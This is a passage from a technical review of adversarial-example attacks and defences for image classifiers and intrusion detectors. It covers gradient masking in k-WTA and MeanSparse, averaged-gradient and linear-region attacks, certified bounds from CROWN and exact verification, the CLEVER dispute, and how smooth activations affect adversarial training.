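Xiao and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 with k-WTA had an accuracy under attack of 13.1% after normal training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on the released models, which used γ = 0.1, for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly and did not reliably rise. The attack found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance.

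In a plot along a random direction from an image, the logit margin stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at any point was therefore correct, but only for that point's plateau. An attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 3%) has to cross many plateaus.

Their solution was to average the gradient over many of them. At each step, they drew random perturbations δ from a normal distribution whose standard deviation equalled the budget, and computed the gradient of the loss at both x + δ and x − δ. With M gradients in total, the average is

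ḡ(x) = (1/M) Σ ∇L(x + δᵢ, y)

up to a constant factor. If each gradient is a shared trend plus independent noise, averaging M of them divides the noise by √M. Tramèr and colleagues used M = 20,000, which would reduce it about 140-fold. They repeated this for 100 steps, so the attack needed two million gradients per image. The accuracy of the normally trained network fell from 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 0.16%.

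Tramèr and colleagues also call this method a black-box attack, but a black-box attack would estimate the slope from changes in the loss rather than from gradients. The two estimates differ here because only changes in the loss include the jumps. Either way, the attacker samples the network across the whole budget instead of relying on its slope at one point, and does not need the smooth substitute that Xiao and colleagues thought an attacker would have to find.

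The only attacks in the original tests that did not use the target's gradient were transfer attacks. Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ a great deal internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can therefore rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. An attack that queries the defended network itself would have been a better check. For example, if a model rounds its logits very finely, its gradient is zero everywhere, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two points a small distance apart.

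### Why adversarial training came out worse

Without k-WTA, adversarial training gives much higher accuracy under attack than 0.16%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists 44.04% for a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, with the same dataset and budget. That network is larger than a ResNet-18, but size could not explain such a large gap. Replacing the activation with k-WTA had removed nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training.

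The probable reason is that adversarial training depends on its own attack. At each step, the trainer attacks the current network and trains it to classify the results correctly. If the activation makes the attack fail, the network trains on inputs only slightly harder than the originals and never on the ones that would fool it. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many defences that were combined with adversarial training. Hiding the gradient can therefore be harmful even when it is added to a real defence.

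Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these large jumps in the logits could themselves create adversarial examples, at inputs that an ordinary network would have classified correctly with high confidence.

A different k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121, did somewhat better on the leaderboard. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. One run of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced this to 7.40%. Nobody on the leaderboard has reported results for the averaged-gradient attack on this network, so its true robust accuracy could be lower.

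A k-WTA network is much harder to attack than a shallow ReLU network, because its scores jump and its gradient is valid only over tiny distances. A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so an attack that works on k-WTA should have little trouble with a shallow ReLU network. The defeat of k-WTA shows that a low success rate for PGD is weak evidence of robustness when the activation is thought to be spoiling PGD's gradient, but it does not show that ReLU's advantage in the intrusion-detection study was false.

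### The wider record

In the best-known count, from 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past seven of nine defences at least partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen more, all from leading machine-learning conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

Those thirteen defences had already been tested. Almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly all did. But researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and most of their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

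Only some of the thirteen defences hid the gradient, sometimes by accident. One defence, based on error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but is numerically unstable on a computer. Removing that step broke the defence. Another defence, which did not mask gradients, was a detector that rejected inputs whose logits changed too much under random noise. It failed because an attacker could imitate the logits of a normal image.

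Breaking a defence also does not always reduce its accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques might still have merit. One of the thirteen defences replaced the usual cross-entropy loss and, like k-WTA, failed because its gradient was valid only over very short distances. An adversarially trained network that uses this loss has a robust accuracy of 43.48% on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training, though the two networks have different architectures.

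These counts reflect some selection, because researchers choose which defences to attack and rarely publish failed attacks. Tests with AutoAttack cover a broader sample. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to need no tuning, and it combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on logits that is unaffected by the logits' scale. The others are Croce and Hein's boundary attack and Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. According to Talluri (2026) in *AUTO-ART*, a survey and testing toolkit, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Not every drop implies masking, since poorly tuned attacks also inflate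 robust accuracy.

Changing the attack matters less when a network has some real robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run RobustBench, tested an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 58% under PGD, 54% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 52% when they added the logit-based version. By contrast, changing the attack cut the adversarially trained k-WTA network's accuracy from 50% to almost zero.

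RobustBench generally accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop to classify an input. Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these limits often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they come with a proof. An ordinary ReLU network meets all three conditions, because its gradient only has to be nonzero in general. The rules would exclude a network like the saturated sigmoid one whose gradient was exactly zero for almost every image.

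Similar failures have continued. In 2024, Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* described a defence accepted at a leading security conference whose evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that there had been a visible warning, since 100 steps of PGD had fooled the model less often than a single step of FGSM. The original evaluation had included no adaptive or gradient-free attacks.

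The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence combined predictions from several of a network's layers and added randomness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found severe gradient masking, and adaptive attacks reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These are corrected figures, because an earlier version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. An attack can overstate a model's weakness as well as understate it, but overstatement of this kind is easier to catch because anyone can measure whether an adversarial example is within the budget.

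Talluri lists two further cases from 2025. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain settings of the batch size, the learning rate and the weight given to robustness. Diffusion purification cleans an input with an image generator before classifying it. Earlier tests of this defence had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled its randomness too few times, and the apparent robustness collapsed when researchers corrected both errors.

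### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, also works at the level of the activation function. It is applied to a network that has already been through adversarial training. When an internal feature is within a set distance of its average value, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With an average of 1 and a distance of 0.2, for example, 0.9 and 1.1 both become 1, while 1.3 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

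Inside that band, the output is constant and the derivative is zero, as in an inactive ReLU unit. The same two explanations therefore apply. MeanSparse might really block small perturbations, or it might only prevent the attack from finding the changes that would push a feature out of the band.

The defence seemed to help under AutoAttack. The leaderboard's maintainers also list results for APGD with backward-pass substitution, which lets the gradient through the band. The robust accuracies below come from the RobustBench tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and all use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

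| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, substituted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, a gain of one to two points became a loss. The losses are mostly small, so MeanSparse may have done little harm, but there is no sign of the improvement that AutoAttack had measured. AutoAttack can therefore miss masking even though one of its four attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradient. Square Attack has a limited number of queries and may not find the last few per cent of adversarial examples on a network that is already hard to fool.

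MeanSparse's flat bands made accuracy under attack look about two to three points higher than it was, whereas k-WTA's jumps inflated it by fifty. A zero derivative in part of a unit's range therefore sometimes weakens an attack only slightly.

### Do real intruders need a gradient?

elShehaby and Matrawy have a practical answer to all this. An intrusion detector is an internal system that outsiders can neither inspect nor query, so a real intruder has no gradient to follow. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that anyone has ever used gradients to evade a detector in a real attack. They also note that traffic features are correlated and constrained, so an attacker cannot set each one freely. By their account, the most practical attacks are "blind" perturbations, which need no knowledge of the model at all.

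They conclude that a white-box test is deliberately harsh, so a detector that survives it should do even better in practice. They also conclude that computationally heavy defences against gradient attacks offer too little benefit for intrusion detection, which makes a design that needs no extra computation more attractive. Their small detector trained in about eight seconds.

The first conclusion conflicts with their own explanation of ReLU's advantage, because other attacks can succeed more often against a masked network than a white-box gradient attack does. In Papernot and colleagues' black-box experiment, for instance, adversarial examples made with a substitute model succeeded almost four times as often as those made with the target's own gradient.

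Transfer attacks and query attacks don't use the target's gradient. For a transfer attack, an intruder can train a substitute with a different activation function from the target's, such as ELU or tanh, whose gradients were easier to follow in the intrusion-detection study. In a query attack, the intruder sends inputs to the target and observes its scores or labels. According to Tramèr and colleagues, decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run for long enough.

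Transfer attacks can work well when the substitute is close to the target. One defence listed on RobustBench added a neural-ODE block, which processes features by solving a differential equation, to an existing network. The modified network had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples made on the original network lowered this to 64.20%, which is below the original network's 66.56%.

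A detector that outsiders cannot query is much better protected, because query attacks are mostly out of reach. If the detector blocks traffic automatically, an intruder can learn something from which connections get through, but each result is noisy, and thousands of failed attempts could alert the people watching the network. Transfer attacks are still possible in principle, because an intruder can train a substitute model on public data such as CSE-CIC-IDS2018. How well they would work depends on how closely those data resemble the target's own traffic, which features the target uses, and whether real packets can produce the required changes. For such detectors, elShehaby and Matrawy have a good case that evasion is harder than laboratory results suggest.

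Still, at the largest budget, the white-box gradient attacks succeeded on fewer than 30% of inputs to the small ReLU detector. A transfer attack that succeeded on 40% would be enough to show that this figure was too low, and that rate is within the limit that Tramèr and colleagues describe as typical.

Such a detector gets its protection from secrecy, which protects a tanh detector equally well. Masking adds nothing against an intruder who has no access to the gradient. It adds little if the weights leak or the intruder is an insider, because someone with the weights can substitute another derivative or run a query attack on a private copy. Masking reliably stops only attackers who have the full model but use standard attack software without adapting it.

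The argument about real intruders therefore supports spending less on defences against gradient attacks, but gives no reason to prefer ReLU to tanh or ELU. ReLU detectors would resist blind perturbations better only if they were truly more robust to those changes. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test this and leave the effect of practical, constrained perturbations to future work.

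## What do measurements that do not rely on an attack's gradient show?

In the main published comparison, proofs of robustness guarantee a larger safe distance for ReLU networks than for tanh networks. Gradient masking cannot cause this difference, because the proofs involve no attack. But the proofs are too loose to show which networks are more robust. Exact methods find the true safe distance, but only for ReLU and other piecewise linear networks. They can therefore show how far PGD overestimates a ReLU network's robustness, but not how ReLU compares with tanh.

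### Enclosing each activation between two lines

A certified bound is a distance within which a proof rules out any adversarial example. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which computes such bounds for many activation functions. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines, because the largest and smallest values of a linear function within a perturbation budget are easy to calculate.

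For a given ε, CROWN computes the lowest value l and the highest value u that each pre-activation z can reach. In the first layer, l and u follow from the same limit as the earlier switching condition. CROWN then chooses one line that stays above the activation function between l and u, and another that stays below it.

For ReLU there are three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the unit stays active, and both lines are simply z.
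- If u is at most 0, the unit stays inactive, and both lines are 0.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the function's values at the two ends. The lower line is z if u is at least as large as |l|, and 0 otherwise.

The lines match ReLU exactly unless the unit can switch between inactive and active. Tanh is curved, so its lines never match it exactly. If the interval is entirely positive, tanh bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and the chord between the interval's two ends lies below. These positions swap if the interval is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, the upper line usually starts at the left end and touches the curve to the right of zero, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero.

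To find a lower bound on a score, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each activation with its lower line if the weight that follows is positive, and with its upper line if that weight is negative. Repeating this down to the input produces a linear function Ω·x′ + c that never exceeds the score. Its smallest value within the budget is

Ω·x + c − ε · Σᵢ |Ωᵢ|

An upper bound works the same way. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for another class, no perturbation within ε can raise the other class's score above the correct one's. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

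A zero derivative at x cannot make CROWN's bounds wrong, because the lines cover every value the unit can take within the budget. In the earlier one-unit example, where ReLU's zero gradient stopped FGSM, CROWN gives the true distance for both the ReLU version (0.150) and the tanh version (0.155). In larger networks the bounds become loose, because the proof assumes the worst case for every unit at once.

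### ReLU's larger certified distances

Zhang and colleagues averaged the certified distances over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class for each. The figures below measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
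| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 units | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |

They left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate.

ReLU's certified distance is about twice tanh's on both datasets, so ReLU can look more robust even when there is no attack for gradient masking to hinder. Inactive units can give ReLU a real advantage at small budgets, which would also fit this result. However, Dror and colleagues' MNIST results, which came partly from a gradient-free attack, suggested the opposite.

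The sigmoid result shows that saturation alone does not explain tanh's low figure. Sigmoid saturates on both sides too, yet its certified distance is much closer to ReLU's. The two functions are in fact the same apart from scaling and a shift:

σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2)

Rescaling the weights and adjusting the biases can therefore turn any sigmoid network into a tanh network that computes exactly the same scores. CROWN's lines can be rescaled in the same way, so the certified distance need not change either. The gap between 0.0118 and 0.0212 must then come from differences in the trained weights. If training can cause nearly a twofold difference between two equivalent activations, it could also cause much of the difference between ReLU and tanh.

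Training differed between the networks because Zhang and colleagues took the ReLU networks from earlier work and trained the others themselves, choosing the learning rate and weight decay that gave similar accuracy. Weight decay penalises large weights, and smaller weights limit how much a perturbation can change each unit's value, so the choice of weight decay could directly affect the certified distance.

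The MNIST results also contain a discrepancy, because the paper's appendix lists the same tanh and sigmoid figures under four-layer networks instead of three-layer ones. The running times suggest that the appendix labels are wrong. If they are right, tanh has a larger certified distance than ReLU at four layers, where ReLU's is only 0.0100. Sigmoid's four-layer certified distance is larger than ReLU's whichever labels are correct, at about 0.020 against 0.010. The CIFAR-10 results are more consistent, with ReLU's certified distance two to three times tanh's in all three architectures.

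### How loose are the certified distances?

A certified distance is only a lower bound on the true distance, and for ReLU networks the gap can be large. On MNIST, going from two layers to four cut the average certified distance from 0.034 to 0.010, but the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed stayed at 0.13. Much of the fall probably reflects a looser proof rather than a weaker network. The true average for the four-layer network could be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.13, a thirteenfold range, so a twofold difference in certified distance between activations could disappear or reverse in the true distances.

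CROWN may also be looser for tanh than for ReLU, depending on how many ReLU units can switch. If z ranges from −1 to 2, the average gap between CROWN's upper and lower lines is 0.50 for ReLU and 0.37 for tanh, so tanh is not at a disadvantage. If z ranges from 1 to 3, the ReLU lines are exact, but the tanh lines are about 0.09 apart on average with the tangent taken at the midpoint, even though tanh rises by only 0.23 over that interval. At small budgets, many ReLU units cannot switch, which would favour ReLU in the certified results even if the true distances were equal.

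Splitting the interval and proving each part separately would make the tanh bound tighter. In the last example, a split at z = 2 reduces the average gap from 0.09 to 0.025. However, each unit split in two can double the number of cases to prove.

### Exact verification of ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, a verifier can avoid this looseness altogether. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake give each unit that might switch an extra variable a, which must be either 0 or 1. The unit's output h then has to satisfy four conditions:

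h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0, so the unit is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, so it is active. Together, the conditions reproduce ReLU exactly. A solver looks for an input within the budget that satisfies the conditions for every unit and gets the wrong label. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the budget.

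If n units might switch, the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations, so solving time depends more on the number of such units than on the size of the network. One 400-unit network averaged 55 such units per image, and the solver took under four seconds on each image. A 500-unit network had 298, and the solver ran out of time on 16% of images.

Tjeng and colleagues used this method to find the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST classifiers and compared it with PGD's estimate. Each row below is a separate network, trained to be provably robust at the budget shown.

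| Budget ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's overestimate grew from 0.3 points at the smallest budget to 9.8 at the largest. PGD mostly missed adversarial examples when the nearest one was close to the edge of the budget. In that case, adversarial examples probably fill only a small part of the space that PGD searches, so few random starts lead to one. PGD can therefore fail even when no gradient is zero.

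This could exaggerate a real difference between activations. If the nearest adversarial examples were slightly further from the original inputs in ReLU detectors than in tanh detectors, but still within the budget, PGD would miss more of them in the ReLU detectors. A small advantage in distance would then look like a large advantage in robust accuracy.

Exact verification also directly measures how loose certified bounds are. In small MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, the best certified bound available at the time was less than half the true distance under the max-norm. CROWN was not in that comparison, but on larger ReLU networks it improved on one of the methods tested by up to 28%.

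All the networks in the table had special training, so the results do not show how far PGD overestimates the robustness of an ordinary ReLU detector. The small detector that elShehaby and Matrawy recommend has one hidden layer and 30 features, so it should be easy to verify exactly. Their tanh and ELU detectors have no equivalent test, because a finite number of linear conditions cannot exactly describe a curved function.

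### Attacks that search linear regions

Exact verification becomes slow for large networks, but the linear regions of a ReLU network allow a faster search. The scores are linear within each region, so finding the nearest adversarial example in that region is easy.

Sometimes that example is also the nearest one anywhere. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare two distances from x. With two classes and the max-norm, the distance to the decision boundary, if the region's linear function held everywhere, is

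d_D = m / Σᵢ |∂m/∂xᵢ|

where m is the logit margin. The distance to the edge of the region is the smallest value, over all hidden units, of

|zⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ|

Let d_B stand for the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region, and d_D for the distance to the decision boundary calculated from the network's linear function in that region. If d_D is no larger than d_B, it is the true distance to the decision boundary. Otherwise, d_B is a certified lower bound on that distance. This extends the earlier switching condition to deeper layers, since no unit can switch within a distance of d_B. The regions of ordinary networks are so small that the bound is of little use, but with a training penalty that enlarges them, the exact distance could be computed for up to 99% of test inputs.

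Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, search many regions instead of one. They start from an adversarial example that a faster attack found and pick random points around it. For each point, they solve for the adversarial example in its region that is closest to the original input. If this example is closer than the best one so far, the search continues around it.

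The attack still uses derivatives, because it needs the linear function in each region. But it calculates them at many points near known adversarial examples, where units that were inactive at the original input may already be active. In the one-unit ReLU example, the unit is active at any sampled point above 0.1, and solving the resulting linear equation gives the boundary at 0.15, even though the gradient at x = 0 is zero.

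An exact solver confirmed that Croce and Hein's attack found the closest possible adversarial example for all 50 images tested on two small MNIST networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations that were on average 3% larger on one network and 7% larger on the other, and about 45% larger in the worst case. Croce and Hein did not test PGD.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* does compare its attack with PGD. Croce, Rauber and Hein extended the search to networks with up to 2.8 million units and started it from training images of other classes, so it no longer depended on another attack. The budgets below limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so they are not comparable with the max-norm budgets above. For each network, the table shows the budget at which single-start PGD most overestimated robust accuracy relative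 to the linear-region attack.

| Network | Budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.0 | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 0.8 | 26.8% | 23.4% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.4 | 18.2% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |

For the ordinary ReLU networks, PGD with one start overestimated robust accuracy by 8 to 16 points at these budgets. At the smallest budgets tested, the two attacks gave accuracies within a point of each other. Anything that makes PGD fail can contribute to these gaps, so ReLU's zero derivatives account for at most part of them.

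The adversarially trained MNIST network looked highly robust under PGD, but the linear-region attack fooled it on almost every image. The network was trained with the max-norm, so this test measured a kind of robustness it had not been trained for. Even with 10,000 restarts, PGD's estimate of robustness was 50 points too high, which shows that agreement between many random starts can be misleading.

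Among elShehaby and Matrawy's deep adversarially trained detectors, attack success was about 40 points lower for ReLU. PGD's errors on the ordinary ReLU networks here are too small to explain that gap, but its error on the adversarially trained one is large enough. The comparison is rough because the data and the type of budget differ. The search needs linear regions, so it cannot measure how much PGD overestimates the robustness of a tanh or ELU network.

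### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER is a robustness score that works with any of these activations, but it estimates the distance instead of proving it. Let g be the correct class's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong class. If the slope of g never exceeds L within a radius R of the input, the network cannot switch to the wrong class within a distance of

min( g(x)/L, R )

For the max-norm, the slope is the sum of the absolute derivatives. If g(x) is 2 and L is 20, the network is safe up to a distance of 0.1, provided R is at least that large. L is hard to find, so CLEVER computes the gradient at many random points within the radius and estimates L statistically from the largest values. If it underestimates L, it overestimates the safe distance.

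Goodfellow argued that gradient masking causes this error. With his staircase function in front of the network, CLEVER almost certainly samples only zero gradients, so it treats the network as constant and perfectly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp satisfies the theory, and CLEVER would still almost never sample a nonzero gradient. Goodfellow added that rounding in saturated sigmoid units could have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

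Weng and colleagues, who include some of CLEVER's creators, replied that CLEVER avoids a saturated softmax because it uses the logits. Its random sampling can also escape masking confined to a small area around the input. For a staircase or similar input transformation, they set the transformation's derivative to 1 in the backward pass.

Two transformations that hide the gradient did not raise the CLEVER score of a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the colour depth reduced to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

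The reply works when the evaluator knows what is hiding the gradient and has a good substitute for it. Goodfellow had already allowed for that case and was mainly concerned with masking that nobody has noticed. Using the logits also does not fix saturated units inside the network, as in the sigmoid network that Brendel and Bethge examined.

CLEVER's scores look plausible on ordinary networks. For the four-layer MNIST ReLU network that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average score was 0.079, between the certified distance of 0.010 and the attack's distance of 0.13. Because it is below the attack's distance, the average score is not obviously too high, but the true distance could still be below 0.079.

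Inactive ReLU units can also mislead CLEVER, even without a staircase or rounding. In the earlier example with 100 features, fewer than one random point in ten million switches on the single inactive unit. Weng and colleagues' ImageNet test used about 205,000 samples per estimate. With that many random points within 0.3 of the input, CLEVER would almost certainly sample only zero gradients and return the maximum score of 0.3, twice the true distance of 0.15.

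## Do smooth activations give real robustness in adversarial training?

Smooth activations can make adversarially trained networks more robust, but the gain depends on the dataset, the function's exact shape and the training settings. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under a 200-step attack by nine points. On CIFAR-10, the best smooth functions typically beat ReLU by one to three points, while ordinary SiLU and ELU often do worse than ReLU.

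### Why a poor gradient matters twice

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attack:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no component of δ exceeds ε

Both the attack that finds δ and the weight update that follows need a gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradients of the score are:

- with respect to the input, for the attack: Σⱼ vⱼ φ′(zⱼ) wⱼ
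- with respect to unit j's weights, for the update: vⱼ φ′(zⱼ) x

Adversarial training uses the activation's derivative φ′ to compute both the attack and the weight update. If φ′ poorly predicts how the activation responds to a change in its input, the attack produces examples that are too easy, and the update moves the weights in a worse direction. K-winners-take-all was an extreme case of the first problem.

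Xie and colleagues measured the two effects separately on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks on examples from a one-step attack with a budget of 4 grey levels, then tested them with 200 steps of PGD. They replaced ReLU's derivative with that of a steep softplus, in the backward pass only, for the attack, the weight updates, or both.

| Smoother derivative used for | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
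|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks use ReLU, so the gains come from better weights and not from a different activation at test time. Changing the weight updates contributed more to these gains than changing the attack.

Extra computation during training was less effective. Adding a second attack step raised accuracy under attack by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as long raised accuracy on unmodified images by 2.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.8 points.

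Accuracy under attack rose further when the forward pass also used a smooth function. It reached 38.7% with the steep softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. A ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4%.

The SiLU result does not look like gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 48.7% under 5 attack steps, 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly stopped improving. Doubling the perturbation limit lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and a limit of 16 grey levels reduced it to zero. PGD could still have missed some adversarial examples. But if ReLU's zero derivatives had hindered the attack, ReLU's measured accuracy of 33.0% would be too high, and SiLU's true advantage would be larger.

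### The kink and the zero half

ReLU differs from SiLU in two ways that could matter here: its derivative is zero for all negative inputs, and it jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. To separate them, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and

z − (1/α) ln(αz + 1)

for positive ones. Its derivative there is αz/(1 + αz), which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The network learns α during training, starting from a large value such as 400, at which the derivative already reaches 0.8 at z = 0.01.

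SmoothReLU scored 40.3% under attack, 7.3 points above ReLU and 2 points below SiLU. So most of SiLU's advantage over ReLU on ImageNet does not require a nonzero derivative for negative inputs. The abrupt change in ReLU's derivative at zero is a much bigger problem for training than inactive units are.

A second experiment added a kink to a smooth function. ELU has a parameter α, usually 1, that sets the level at which it flattens out for negative inputs. With α = 2, ELU flattens out at −2, but its slope also jumps from 2 to 1 at zero. CELU flattens out at the same level without the jump. The two functions are identical at α = 1, where they scored 41.1%. At α = 2, ELU fell to 33.2%, about the same as ReLU, while CELU lost only half a percentage point.

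In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal varied each part of the activation function separately in ResNet-18 networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack. Changing only the negative side, by giving it a slope or an ELU-like curve, did not improve robustness over ReLU, which outputs zero there. Changes near zero and on the positive side did improve it.

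This fits SmoothReLU's success, since a flat negative side again did no harm. It fits the ELU experiment less well. Ordinary ELU has no kink, yet it did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10. One of Dai and colleagues' better functions also keeps ReLU's kink at zero and bends upwards for positive inputs, although it gained at most about half a point when the network learned the amount of bending. So removing the kink is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to improve on ReLU.

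### Smaller and less consistent gains on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues had already seen this problem in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. Under AutoAttack, GELU beat ReLU by 0.7 points and softplus beat it by 2.3, but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse than ReLU. The SiLU and ELU networks also had higher training error than the ReLU network, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so they had trouble learning the task at all.

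In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared six activations in a larger network, WRN-28-10. They trained with ten attack steps and tested with a combination of strong gradient attacks. SiLU came first, but by only 0.6 points, or 1.1 with 500,000 extra training images. Softplus and ELU fell below ReLU in both settings, and GELU clearly beat ReLU only with the extra images. They concluded that smoothness does not reliably help and that ReLU "remains a good choice".

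SiLU's lead is small but probably not just noise, since the standard deviation across ten ReLU networks was about a quarter of a point. The comparison slightly favours the other activations, because each of their figures comes from the better of two networks while ReLU's is an average. That should add only about 0.1 points.

The table shows accuracy under attack for the three activations that all these studies include. The ImageNet row uses 200-step PGD, and the other rows use stronger combinations of attacks.

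| Study and network | ReLU | ELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| The same, with extra images | 58.4% | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.5% | 45.4% | 47.4% |
| The same, with extra images | 53.7% | 51.6% | 54.1% |
| Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 52.0% | 43.9% | 48.4% |
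| The same, with extra images | 59.3% | 50.8% | 55.1% |

The weak one-step attack used in training may partly explain the ImageNet result, since a smoother derivative should help most when the attack uses it only once. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues also trained with one step on CIFAR-10, where SiLU and ELU still did worse.

ELU's column is the most relevant to the intrusion detectors. On CIFAR-10, ReLU beats ELU in every row, by between 1.6 and 8.5 points, and masking is an unlikely cause because the attacks were strong. Part of the difference arises because the ELU networks classified fewer unmodified images correctly. Attack success rates count only inputs that the network got right before the attack, and by that measure ReLU's advantage ranges from zero to about six points. Among elShehaby and Matrawy's deep adversarially trained detectors,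 it was roughly 40 points. Image classifiers are a loose guide to traffic data, but these results show no real advantage of that size. None of the image comparisons includes tanh.

### Curvature

Singla et al. (2021) argued in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that an activation's curvature (its largest second derivative) matters, rather than smoothness itself. Softplus has a curvature of 0.25 and SiLU has a curvature of 0.5, while ReLU's kink makes its curvature effectively infinite.

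Their argument starts from how far an attacker must move. Suppose the score must change by c to flip the label, its gradient has length g, and its largest second derivative in any direction is ν. If a second-order approximation holds, the attacker must move a Euclidean distance of at least

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

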